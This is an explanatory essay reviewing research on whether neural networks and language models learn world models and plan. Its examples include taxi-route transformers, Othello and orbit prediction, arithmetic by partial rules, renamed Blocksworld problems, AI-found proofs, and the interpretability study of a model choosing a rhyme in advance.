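The networks' preferred next move was legal almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why this proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

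They based better tests on the theory of finite automata. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, and each move changes the intersection. If a machine has no redundant states, then according to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two of its states there is a sequence of inputs that is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long. For example, two intersections can allow the same first two moves and differ only at the third.

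The *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%.

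| Training set | Same state treated alike | Differences found that are real | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The last column probably underrates the networks trained on shortest paths. Their training routes contained no pointless turns, so they may give a legal turn away from the destination a probability below 1% even if they have learned that the street exists. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, which still treated routes to the same place differently half the time.

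The researchers also gave language models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated two different sets of clues alike when both allowed the same seating arrangements.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk network's routes for 6,400 pairs of places to see what kind of city they described. The drawing program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east, and flyovers that crossed above other streets. For comparison, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much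 more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just occasional random errors.

They then forced the taxi off course. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, always leaving some way to reach the destination:

| Training set | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
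| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A typical route in the shortest-paths training set has about 38 moves. If 1% of moves are replaced, about two rides in three have no replacement, so a success rate of 69% suggests that a single forced move usually made the ride fail. When the researchers chose the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, even the random-walk network's success rate fell to 51% at the highest detour rate.

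The table of next moves described above would handle every one of these detours, because it depends only on the taxi's current position and destination. So the shortest-path networks either weren't using a complete table of that kind or lost track of the taxi's position. A network that does handle detours might be using such a table rather than planning.

### What later researchers found inside

Some of the weakness came from how the researchers trained the networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass through the random-walk data is generally not enough for performance to level off, and that adding layers helps substantially. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks handled detours better after 30 passes through the shortest-path data with a modified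 training method.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) gave a more fundamental reply in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internal state of the random-walk network, whose directions had produced the map with flyovers, and found an accurate map of Manhattan in it. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the internal state at least 90% of the time. In 89% of cases, they could also read off which intersection a legal move would lead to.

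To check that the network uses this map, the researchers changed the position recorded in its internal state to an intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the false position. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers substituted random intersections.

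The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal record of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they fixed the compass to point north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

They traced the bad directions to the way the network stores positions. In effect, the network has a good map but sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position on it. It uses 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. When the pattern for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may output a move that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination,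 which is very rare in the training routes.

The failed compression tests have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the test. In every pair, the network's internal state gave the correct intersection after both routes. The errors arose later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers strengthened the correct position in the internal state after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in their version of the test with unlikely detours rose from 63% to 72%. Some of the network's failures therefore come from losing track of its position, though many remained after this correction.

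The networks trained on shortest paths are different:

| Training set | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection read correctly | Error when steered by the compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 24% | 26° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17% | 12% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 18° |

Using a different method and a less demanding measure, Vafa and colleagues had identified the current intersection in 91% of examples from the shortest-path network, so the network does keep some record of its position. But the evidence that it has a usable map is poor. It usually found the shortest route, and it fits the description of a system that gives good directions without a coherent map much better than the random-walk network does.

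Even the network with the good map may not plan. Beckmann and colleagues describe one mechanism that favours legal moves and another that favours moves towards the destination. Together these amount to a fixed rule of preferring an available street that heads towards the destination. The network can follow this rule without comparing where two routes would lead.

### Planets and Othello boards

A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives from the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched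 for a formula that fitted its answers in five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance.

They found something similar in Othello. After further training to reproduce the board, a network often got the board wrong, but its wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. It had recovered enough of the position to choose a legal move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar internal patterns. They think this is useful because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal move. So a network can group situations by what it can do next and still have a map.

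In a reply to the planetary result, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Its internal codes never formed an accurate scale of distance, which Newton's law requires. They gave a network ordinary numbers instead and added small errors to the training data to make the network more robust. What it learned depended on how many past positions it received. Its internal state contained the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, when it received 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it received only two.

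Liu and colleagues showed that the networks contained the information, but not that they used it. Still, their result suggests that failing a test for one world model doesn't mean a network has only a jumble of rules. The network that saw more positions had a different compact description and predicted orbits better than the network with Newton's force.

### Subtraction by many partial rules

The taxi and Othello results support a general view of neural networks as collections of partial rules. Each rule covers some situations, several apply at once, and together they give the right answer in most cases. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, show in detail how this can work. They studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 in a single forward pass.

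Counting can't rule out a lookup table here, because Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and only 501,501 additions have a result of 1,000 or less. The researchers had to look inside the network, where they found that a few components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text. Individual units called *neurons*, in the second half of the network's layers, then raise the scores of possible answers.

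Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to one of the inputs, for example when the first number is even. No neuron has to calculate the answer. To see how such rules can combine, suppose that three of them apply to 226 − 68 and that each adds one point to every answer it favours:

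| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The right answer gets the highest total even though no single rule picks it out. The real network adds up many more rules, with different strengths. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers are enough to account for most of its performance, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of those neurons to patterns they could describe.

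They tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one kind of pattern lowered accuracy on sums where the pattern applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. A shortage of rules didn't explain the mistakes it made with no neurons switched off. The sums it got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

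These results cover single forward passes in models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers chose the pattern categories by eye, and they note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently. A model with a reasoning trace can write out the subtraction column by column and use its partial rules only for the small steps.

### Chaining short computations together

In March 2026, the LessWrong post about shallow circuits applied a similar picture to language models in general. The post calls a model's short computations "shallow" because a forward pass does many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. For example, GPT-3 repeatedly adds up 12,288 products during each pass, and each sum takes only about 14 sequential steps if a computer adds in pairs.

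The post's argument against search relies on how little information gets from one pass to the next, since the token each pass adds to the text carries only about ten bits. Its author compares the model to a row of copies of the same person, each of whom hears the message so far, thinks for about a second, adds one word and passes it on. They would find it hard to carry out a long search, because most of what each had worked out would be lost.

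The comparison leaves out the internal states from earlier passes, as readers of the post objected. Each layer can use the earlier states that the layer below it computed. If layer 10 computes a goal while the network is producing one word, layer 11 can use that result for the next word, even if the goal doesn't appear in the text. An accurate comparison would also give each person most of the previous people's notes.

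This memory has a limit too. Internal information can only move up through the layers, so a chain of internal steps can't be longer than the number of layers (around 100 in a large model), however many words the model writes. To go further, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text, as it does thousands of times in a reasoning trace. The limit therefore restricts planning within the internal state much more than planning in the text.

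Another objection is that shallow parts can form any program, just as logic gates can form a computer that runs a planner. The Sokoban network does something close to planning by combining connections that each follow a tiny rule about neighbouring squares. So a network that consists of partial rules may still plan, depending on whether the rules combine to compare possible futures.

### Small changes that a map would absorb

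Partial rules and planning do lead to different expectations when something changes. Suppose a taxi is driving uptown and either takes a wrong turn or finds that a street has closed:

| System | After a wrong turn | After a street closes |
|---|---|---|
| Next move stored for every intersection and destination | Carries on correctly | Keeps choosing the closed street |
| Partial rules learned from ordinary routes | Often fails | Often fails |
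| Accurate map with search | Carries on correctly | Removes the street from the map and finds another way |

The shortest-path networks behaved as predicted in the middle row. The taxi experiments tested only wrong turns. A closed street would be a better test of planning because even a complete lookup table would fail it. But a network that searched an accurate map could also fail if it had the taxi's location wrong, and Beckmann and colleagues could identify that kind of error only by looking inside the network.

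The prediction about altered chess in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* is one case of a general claim that a task's rarity affects a language model's success more than a person's. A wrong turn hardly makes a journey harder for someone with a map, but it puts the taxi in a position that seldom occurs in training data made up of shortest routes. Random walks contain many such positions, and the network trained on them handled many more detours. This fits the theory, but that network also had the accurate map, so its better driving doesn't show whether it had learned more rules or a better model of the city.

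## Language models on planning problems they have not seen

A wrong turn put the taxi networks in situations that were rare in their training routes. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his group tested language models with unfamiliar wording instead. They took Blocksworld, one of the most familiar planning problems, and replaced its words while keeping its logic.

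### Approximate retrieval and a change of words

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models don't plan but instead do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it may fail to reproduce a text it has seen, but it can also blend many texts into one that nobody wrote. Kambhampati thinks people mistake this blending for reasoning. He compares it to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have tested how well a candidate could reason but now mostly tests whether the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions.

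He also explains why so many people reported that language models could plan. A planner has to know which actions are available and arrange them so that no step interferes with another. Someone who asks a model for a wedding plan gets a sensible list of things to do, but nobody checks whether the steps would work in that order. In Blocksworld the order matters, and a program can check every move.

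*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2024) lists the words used in the renamed version. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it on another block "overcome" and taking it off "feast". The rules still specify when each action is possible and what it changes, so a conventional planning program does the same work as before. A second version uses random strings, which can't mislead a model the way "attack" might.

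Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave these versions to several OpenAI models. They used 600 problems with three to five blocks, and each prompt included one solved example. A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes a reasoning trace, on problems of the same size without an example:

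| System | Original words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
| Fast Downward (conventional planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved a third of the original problems and almost none of the renamed ones. When the prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld, its score on the problems with misleading words rose only to 10%. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so a model that could combine this skill with its ability to solve ordinary Blocksworld should have solved about a third.

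Huang and colleagues trained a model on planning problems, and its behavior looked even more like retrieval. It solved none of the renamed problems and tended to answer with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which the new rules didn't contain.

After extra training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 did a little better, solving about 20% of the original 600. Kambhampati doesn't count this kind of improvement as planning, because the training turns a planning task into a retrieval task. The improvement would be a modest case of amortized planning.

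### Teaching the fixed rule by example

GPT-4 might have failed because nobody had shown it a method. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* tested this explanation on an especially easy kind of problem, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to read the goal from the bottom up and stack the blocks in that order. GPT-4 solved 4% of 261 such problems without any help.

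Worked examples of the fixed rule for all of Blocksworld raised accuracy to 51%, and examples written for this one kind of problem raised it to 59%. Examples that described the whole arrangement after every action, without giving a method, raised it to only 7%. The examples had stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell quickly as the stacks grew taller than that. When the test covered Blocksworld problems of every kind, the general examples made little difference.

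GPT-4 couldn't apply the rule to taller stacks even right after seeing it used, so these failures are evidence against rule-following as well as planning. They fit Kambhampati's account, in which a model does well when the new problem closely resembles the examples.

### Reasoning models and larger problems

o1-preview did far better than GPT-4, but only on small problems. In a further set of 110 problems, with six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of at least 20 actions, it solved 24%. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A program that searched every possibility would have found no solution. The 54 plans look more like the work of a procedure that builds towards a goal without checking whether it is reachable.

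Kambhampati's group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they treated o1-preview as a new kind of system and suggested that OpenAI had trained it to be an "approximate reasoner".

By early 2026 the best models had almost closed the gap between original and renamed problems. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of their 360 new problems and didn't let it use any tools. They then replaced every name with a random string and tried again. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved:

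| System | All 360, original | All 360, renamed | 45 Blocksworld, original | 45 Blocksworld, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

These problems were much larger than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Renaming lowered GPT-5's score by about a quarter but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 planning competition, solved three more of the renamed problems than Gemini did.

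Gemini recognised four of the eight families of problems behind the random strings, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. It might have recalled methods for the families it recognised. Gemini solved 95% as many renamed problems as original ones in the families it didn't recognise, and 93% as many in the families it did. If recall explained its success, renaming should have lowered its score more in the families it didn't recognise. It may have used similarities to familiar problems that don't appear in its trace, but it can't have been matching their wording.

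The renaming test can therefore no longer support Kambhampati's claim about the best models. But a good score doesn't show that a model searches, because the fixed rule works whatever the blocks are called, and Gemini's traces for Blocksworld often followed it.

### Why shortest plans are a harder test

The fixed rule always finds a valid plan, but not always the shortest one. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so producing shortest plans is better evidence of search than producing valid ones. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

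In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, measured the length of Gemini 3 Pro's plans. They gave the model the rules, one solved example and a new problem, with the facts about the blocks in scrambled order. In most problems, Gemini had to dig certain *goal blocks* out of different towers and stack them in a given order.

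Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate actions, so each move takes two. A plan has to clear away every block that covers a goal block. The bottom goal block can stay where it is, and each of the others needs one move to its place. With *g* goal blocks, this gives:

```
shortest plan = 2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (g − 1)
```

In one problem, block 3 has to go on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Moving each of these ten blocks out of the way takes two actions, and moving block 3 onto block 16 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions, and Gemini found it.

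The researchers made four sets of problems that grow in different ways:

| What grows | Problems | Valid plans by Gemini | Of these, shortest possible | Valid plans by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height and number of towers, and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Height of towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
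| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

They also ran a conventional planner that guarantees the shortest plan whenever it finishes. It solved at most one of the 174 problems. But both conventional planners had only 60 seconds per problem, a thirtieth of the time Corrêa and colleagues allowed, so the comparison makes the planners look weaker than they are.

In the first two sets, every valid plan that Gemini wrote was also the shortest possible, including one with 619 actions. In the third set, five of the 14 valid plans were too long, and one took 456 actions where 268 were enough. For the fourth set, Bohnet and colleagues give a success rate of about 58% in the main text, but their full results list only 18 valid plans out of 50. Their detailed results show a less sharp switch from perfect plans to complete failure than they describe.

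A more basic difficulty is that these problems leave out the deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find. In all four sets, the shortest plan moves each block at most once, and a slightly leaner rule finds it every time: take the goal blocks in order from the bottom, move whatever covers the next one to the table, then put that block in its place. Chapman's block-stacker from 1989 works in much the same way. Gemini's shortest plans show impressive bookkeeping, but finding them doesn't require search.

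Gemini's longer plans also suggest that it was following a rule. In the fourth set, the shortest plan moves the upper goal block in each tower straight onto the new stack. Gemini's plans were typically 25% to 35% too long, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it resorted to a less efficient way of clearing blocks. Gemini didn't find the shortest plan with eight or ten towers, although LAMA did.

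The researchers also rewrote the problems to describe a branching diagram instead of blocks. The table became the diagram's root, the towers became its branches, and the actions became ways of detaching and attaching nodes. Gemini did about as well overall, which is further evidence that it doesn't depend on familiar words. In this version of the third set, seven of its plans were exactly one move too long, on problems with four to 104 towers. A procedure with one unnecessary step would produce this pattern, whereas we would expect an unfinished search to waste more moves on larger problems.

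### Two explanations of Gemini's plans

Bohnet and colleagues consider two ways Gemini might have found these plans. The first is that it might simulate the moves step by step in its reasoning trace. Google releases only a summary of each trace, but in the problem with blocks 3 and 16, the summary lists the seven blocks above one and the three above the other, then goes through the moves in order. Across all the sets, successful plans took about 47 tokens of reasoning per action. Failed attempts tended to have unusually long traces, as if the model had run out of room to reason.

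Alternatively, Gemini might have a learned geometry. If its internal patterns for blocks in the same tower lie close together, it could find the right tower by proximity, much like a lookup, instead of tracing it block by block. Bohnet and colleagues raise this possibility because the facts about each tower are scattered through the prompt, and they wonder how the model finds the right ones without reading the whole list each time. However, researchers had seen such a geometry only in networks that learned a particular diagram during training, whereas each arrangement was new to Gemini and appeared only in the prompt.

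Bohnet and colleagues favour the simulation, though they couldn't examine Gemini's internal state and so couldn't rule out some help from a learned geometry. They also describe the simulation as a search, but their evidence for this is poor. The example trace follows each tower upwards and includes no second way of reaching the goal. A search that compares alternatives usually needs more work per step as the alternatives multiply, unless it is very good at guessing which ones to ignore. The steady 47 tokens per action is what we would expect from a procedure that keeps track of the blocks and always has a next step. In a footnote, the researchers accept that they can't rule out "repetitive pattern application".

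### Whether search in a trace is planning by the model

Suppose a trace did contain a search, in which the model writes down two possible first moves in Sussman's anomaly, works out that moving B onto C leaves A buried, and chooses to move C to the table instead. The model plans in this case, though someone might object that the network only predicts text and that the planning is "in the text". The model proposed the moves, predicted their results and chose between them, and the program that feeds each token back to the network contributed nothing to the choice. We say that people who work out a route with pencil and paper have planned it, even if they couldn't have done it in their heads. The same standard applies to the model, although no single forward pass contains the whole comparison.

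If someone else does part of the choosing, a working plan doesn't show that the language model plans by itself. Kambhampati warns about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it. A user who keeps telling a model to try again until its plan works is evaluating the plans for it. Kambhampati recommends having a language model propose plans and a separate program check them. Such a pair may well plan, but the model and the checker share the credit.

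The comparison with pencil and paper also assumes that the written steps influence the final plan. Two findings suggest that they do. Models with reasoning traces greatly outperform earlier models on renamed problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces for renamed problems than for the originals, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. But a longer trace might only reflect a harder problem. The models that write traces were also trained differently, which may have improved the network's internal computation as well as its written steps.

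Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 only slightly. When Valmeekam and colleagues showed it an example that tracked the arrangement after every action and asked it to do the same, its score on the original 600 problems rose from 34% to 36%. On the version with misleading words, it rose from 4% to 9%. A written explanation can also leave out what influenced the answer. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* cites experiments in which every example in the prompt had the answer "A". This made models more likely to answer "A", but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

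A model may not need the trace for a plan that follows a rule, because the plan is also text it can read back. After writing that C goes to the table, the model can use those words to work out where the blocks are now and apply the rule again. The trace matters much more when the right first move depends on what would happen several moves later, as in a problem with many deadlocks.

Researchers could test this directly by changing a trace, for example by deleting one of the seven blocks from the list in Gemini's trace and seeing whether the model then leaves that block out of its plan. None of these planning studies made such a change, so their evidence about traces is much weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban networks, where researchers changed the internal plan and the player took a different route.

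### Proofs that nobody had written

Another weakness of Blocksworld as a test is that people published good rules for solving it decades ago. Open problems in mathematics and computer science are better in this respect, because the training text contains no solutions to them and nobody knows a short rule for finding proofs. A proof, like a plan, is a series of permitted steps from a given starting point to a goal.

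Planning problems that a language model has not seen are a severe test for Cunningham's draft note *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, which holds that models succeed only at tasks sufficiently similar to those in their training data. The theory rests on the observations that language models have more training data than people do and generalize from it less well. Cunningham uses the theory to explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. Such tasks have many parts, so they are more likely to include a rare one. Developers train different models on much the same text, so the theory also explains why those models tend to succeed at the same tasks.

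GPT-4's results on renamed Blocksworld fit the theory well, because renaming makes the problems rare but not logically harder. Gemini's results fit only if "similar" means similar in logic rather than wording.

In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for more than 15 years. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system used several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and found a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The internet already contained a wrong answer. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, the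 conjecture's co-author, recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be mistaken.

Later that month, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved another old problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier method without random choices came extremely close to this speed, and that a method using them had already reached it. He quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

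No one had written either answer before, so the models can't have retrieved them. A defender of the lookup table theory could reply that the training data contained similar work. PSI names several mathematicians whose ideas its proof uses, and a group at Stanford had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August 2026.

Two other results from that autumn are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, relies on a new kind of mathematical code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the code is neither of the two that specialists would expect. OpenAI also proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as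 *n* to the power 9/4. Many experts had been confident that the power was 2, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, so a system that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

These results refute the theory if "sufficiently similar" means that the training data contains nearly the same task. If any proof in the same field is similar enough, the theory is consistent with the results but predicts very little, since the specialists who failed for decades had read the same proofs. The note allows for rare tasks that break down into common ones, and the proofs may be such tasks, because each small step is simple enough for Lean to check. But the hard part was finding steps that fit together, much as the hard part of Sussman's anomaly is ordering the moves.

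The proofs are also better evidence than Blocksworld plans that a system works things out after it receives the question. The system took until the third day to answer PSI's question, which a lookup table would have answered at once, and no fixed rule would have led straight to the proof.

These results show less about which part of the system did the planning. PSI ran many copies of a model within a larger program and used Lean to check the result. If the program generated many attempts and kept the most promising, the system as a whole searched, even if each copy of the model only wrote whatever its training made most likely. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the program contributed and how much the model did.

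The model itself might have compared different approaches in its reasoning trace. It might also have combined many partial rules about which step tends to help, like the chess network that learned to score moves from Stockfish's searches. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so it doesn't show which of these the model did. The published results also leave out the problems that the systems failed to solve. Aaronson assumes that OpenAI had also tried his conjecture before it released 372 results in October 2026, none of which proved it.

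## A rhyme word chosen in advance inside a language model

Researchers have also looked for planning in the internal state of language models, as others did with chess and Sokoban networks. Rhyming couplets suit this search because researchers know roughly what a plan would contain. The second line has to end in a rhyme, and the words before it have to make that ending natural. A model could write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

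In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Haiku is a lightweight model that the company released in October 2024. When they asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model was improvising.

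### A readable stand-in for the network

A language model contains *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues worked around this in five steps:

1. **Train a stand-in.** They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons with 30 million *features*. Only a small share of the features are active at any moment, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic.
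2. **Label the features.** They looked at the texts that activate a feature and named it accordingly.
3. **Correct the stand-in.** For each prompt, they added a correction wherever the stand-in's output differed from Haiku's. They left attention alone and copied Haiku's own pattern of which positions draw on which others.
4. **Trace the computation.** Starting from an output word, they worked backwards to map which active features strengthened which others, and deleted the connections that made little difference.
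5. **Test the map on Haiku.** They suppressed or added features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the map predicted.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

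### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation back from "rabbit" and found that an important part of it took place at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the last word.

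The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features inside Haiku at the line break, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the ending changed along with it. This may be because, on the map, the "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit.

In another test, they suppressed both candidates and inserted a feature for "green" at each position in the text in turn. This affected the last word only when done at the line break.

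To test whether the effect was general, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results were sillier, such as "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

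We would not expect this result from a table of stored lines. Tampering with the lookup might produce nonsense or another stored line, but there is no reason to expect a line that both suits the moonlit first line and ends in the inserted word. A couplet that pairs "light" with "green" is also unlikely to be in the training text, since it doesn't rhyme.

Even if the network used a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination of subject and last word, it would have to select the last word before it could look up the line, and that is most of what the researchers set out to show. "Verdant green" does sound like a stock phrase, which would fit a table of stored lines.

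### Breadcrumbs

A network's internal state may contain information about later words only because features that help it predict the next word also happen to be useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis. For example, a network that has just read about a carrot may activate features for food and animals because they help it predict the next word, and the same features may happen to help it predict "rabbit" several words later. The alternative is *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one.

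Training can produce pre-caching because later positions draw on the internal states of earlier ones. When the training program corrects a bad prediction at the 20th token, it also adjusts what the network computes at the 10th. Wu and colleagues blocked this second adjustment in what they call *myopic training*, so that training improved the computation at each position only to predict the next token. Later positions can still use the earlier states, so if a myopic network predicts text about as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to reach that accuracy.

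The first experiment used a task designed to reward preparation. The network receives a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but sometimes it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. It helps to apply the function to each number on arrival, before the sum is needed. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this, and their error was between 0.003 and 0.1. Myopic networks had an error of about 1, hardly better than the 1.26 they would get by always answering zero.

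On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. The researchers trained networks with the design of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their loss figures imply that, compared with the ordinary network, the myopic network typically gave the correct next token a probability about 11% lower, while a network that couldn't use earlier tokens at all gave it one about 87% lower. So the myopic network kept most of the benefit of earlier text without any deliberate preparation. In a series of larger models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with size.

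These averages are weak evidence about pre-caching in couplets. Most tokens in ordinary text need no preparation, so a network could pre-cache heavily at the end of a line of verse without changing the average much.

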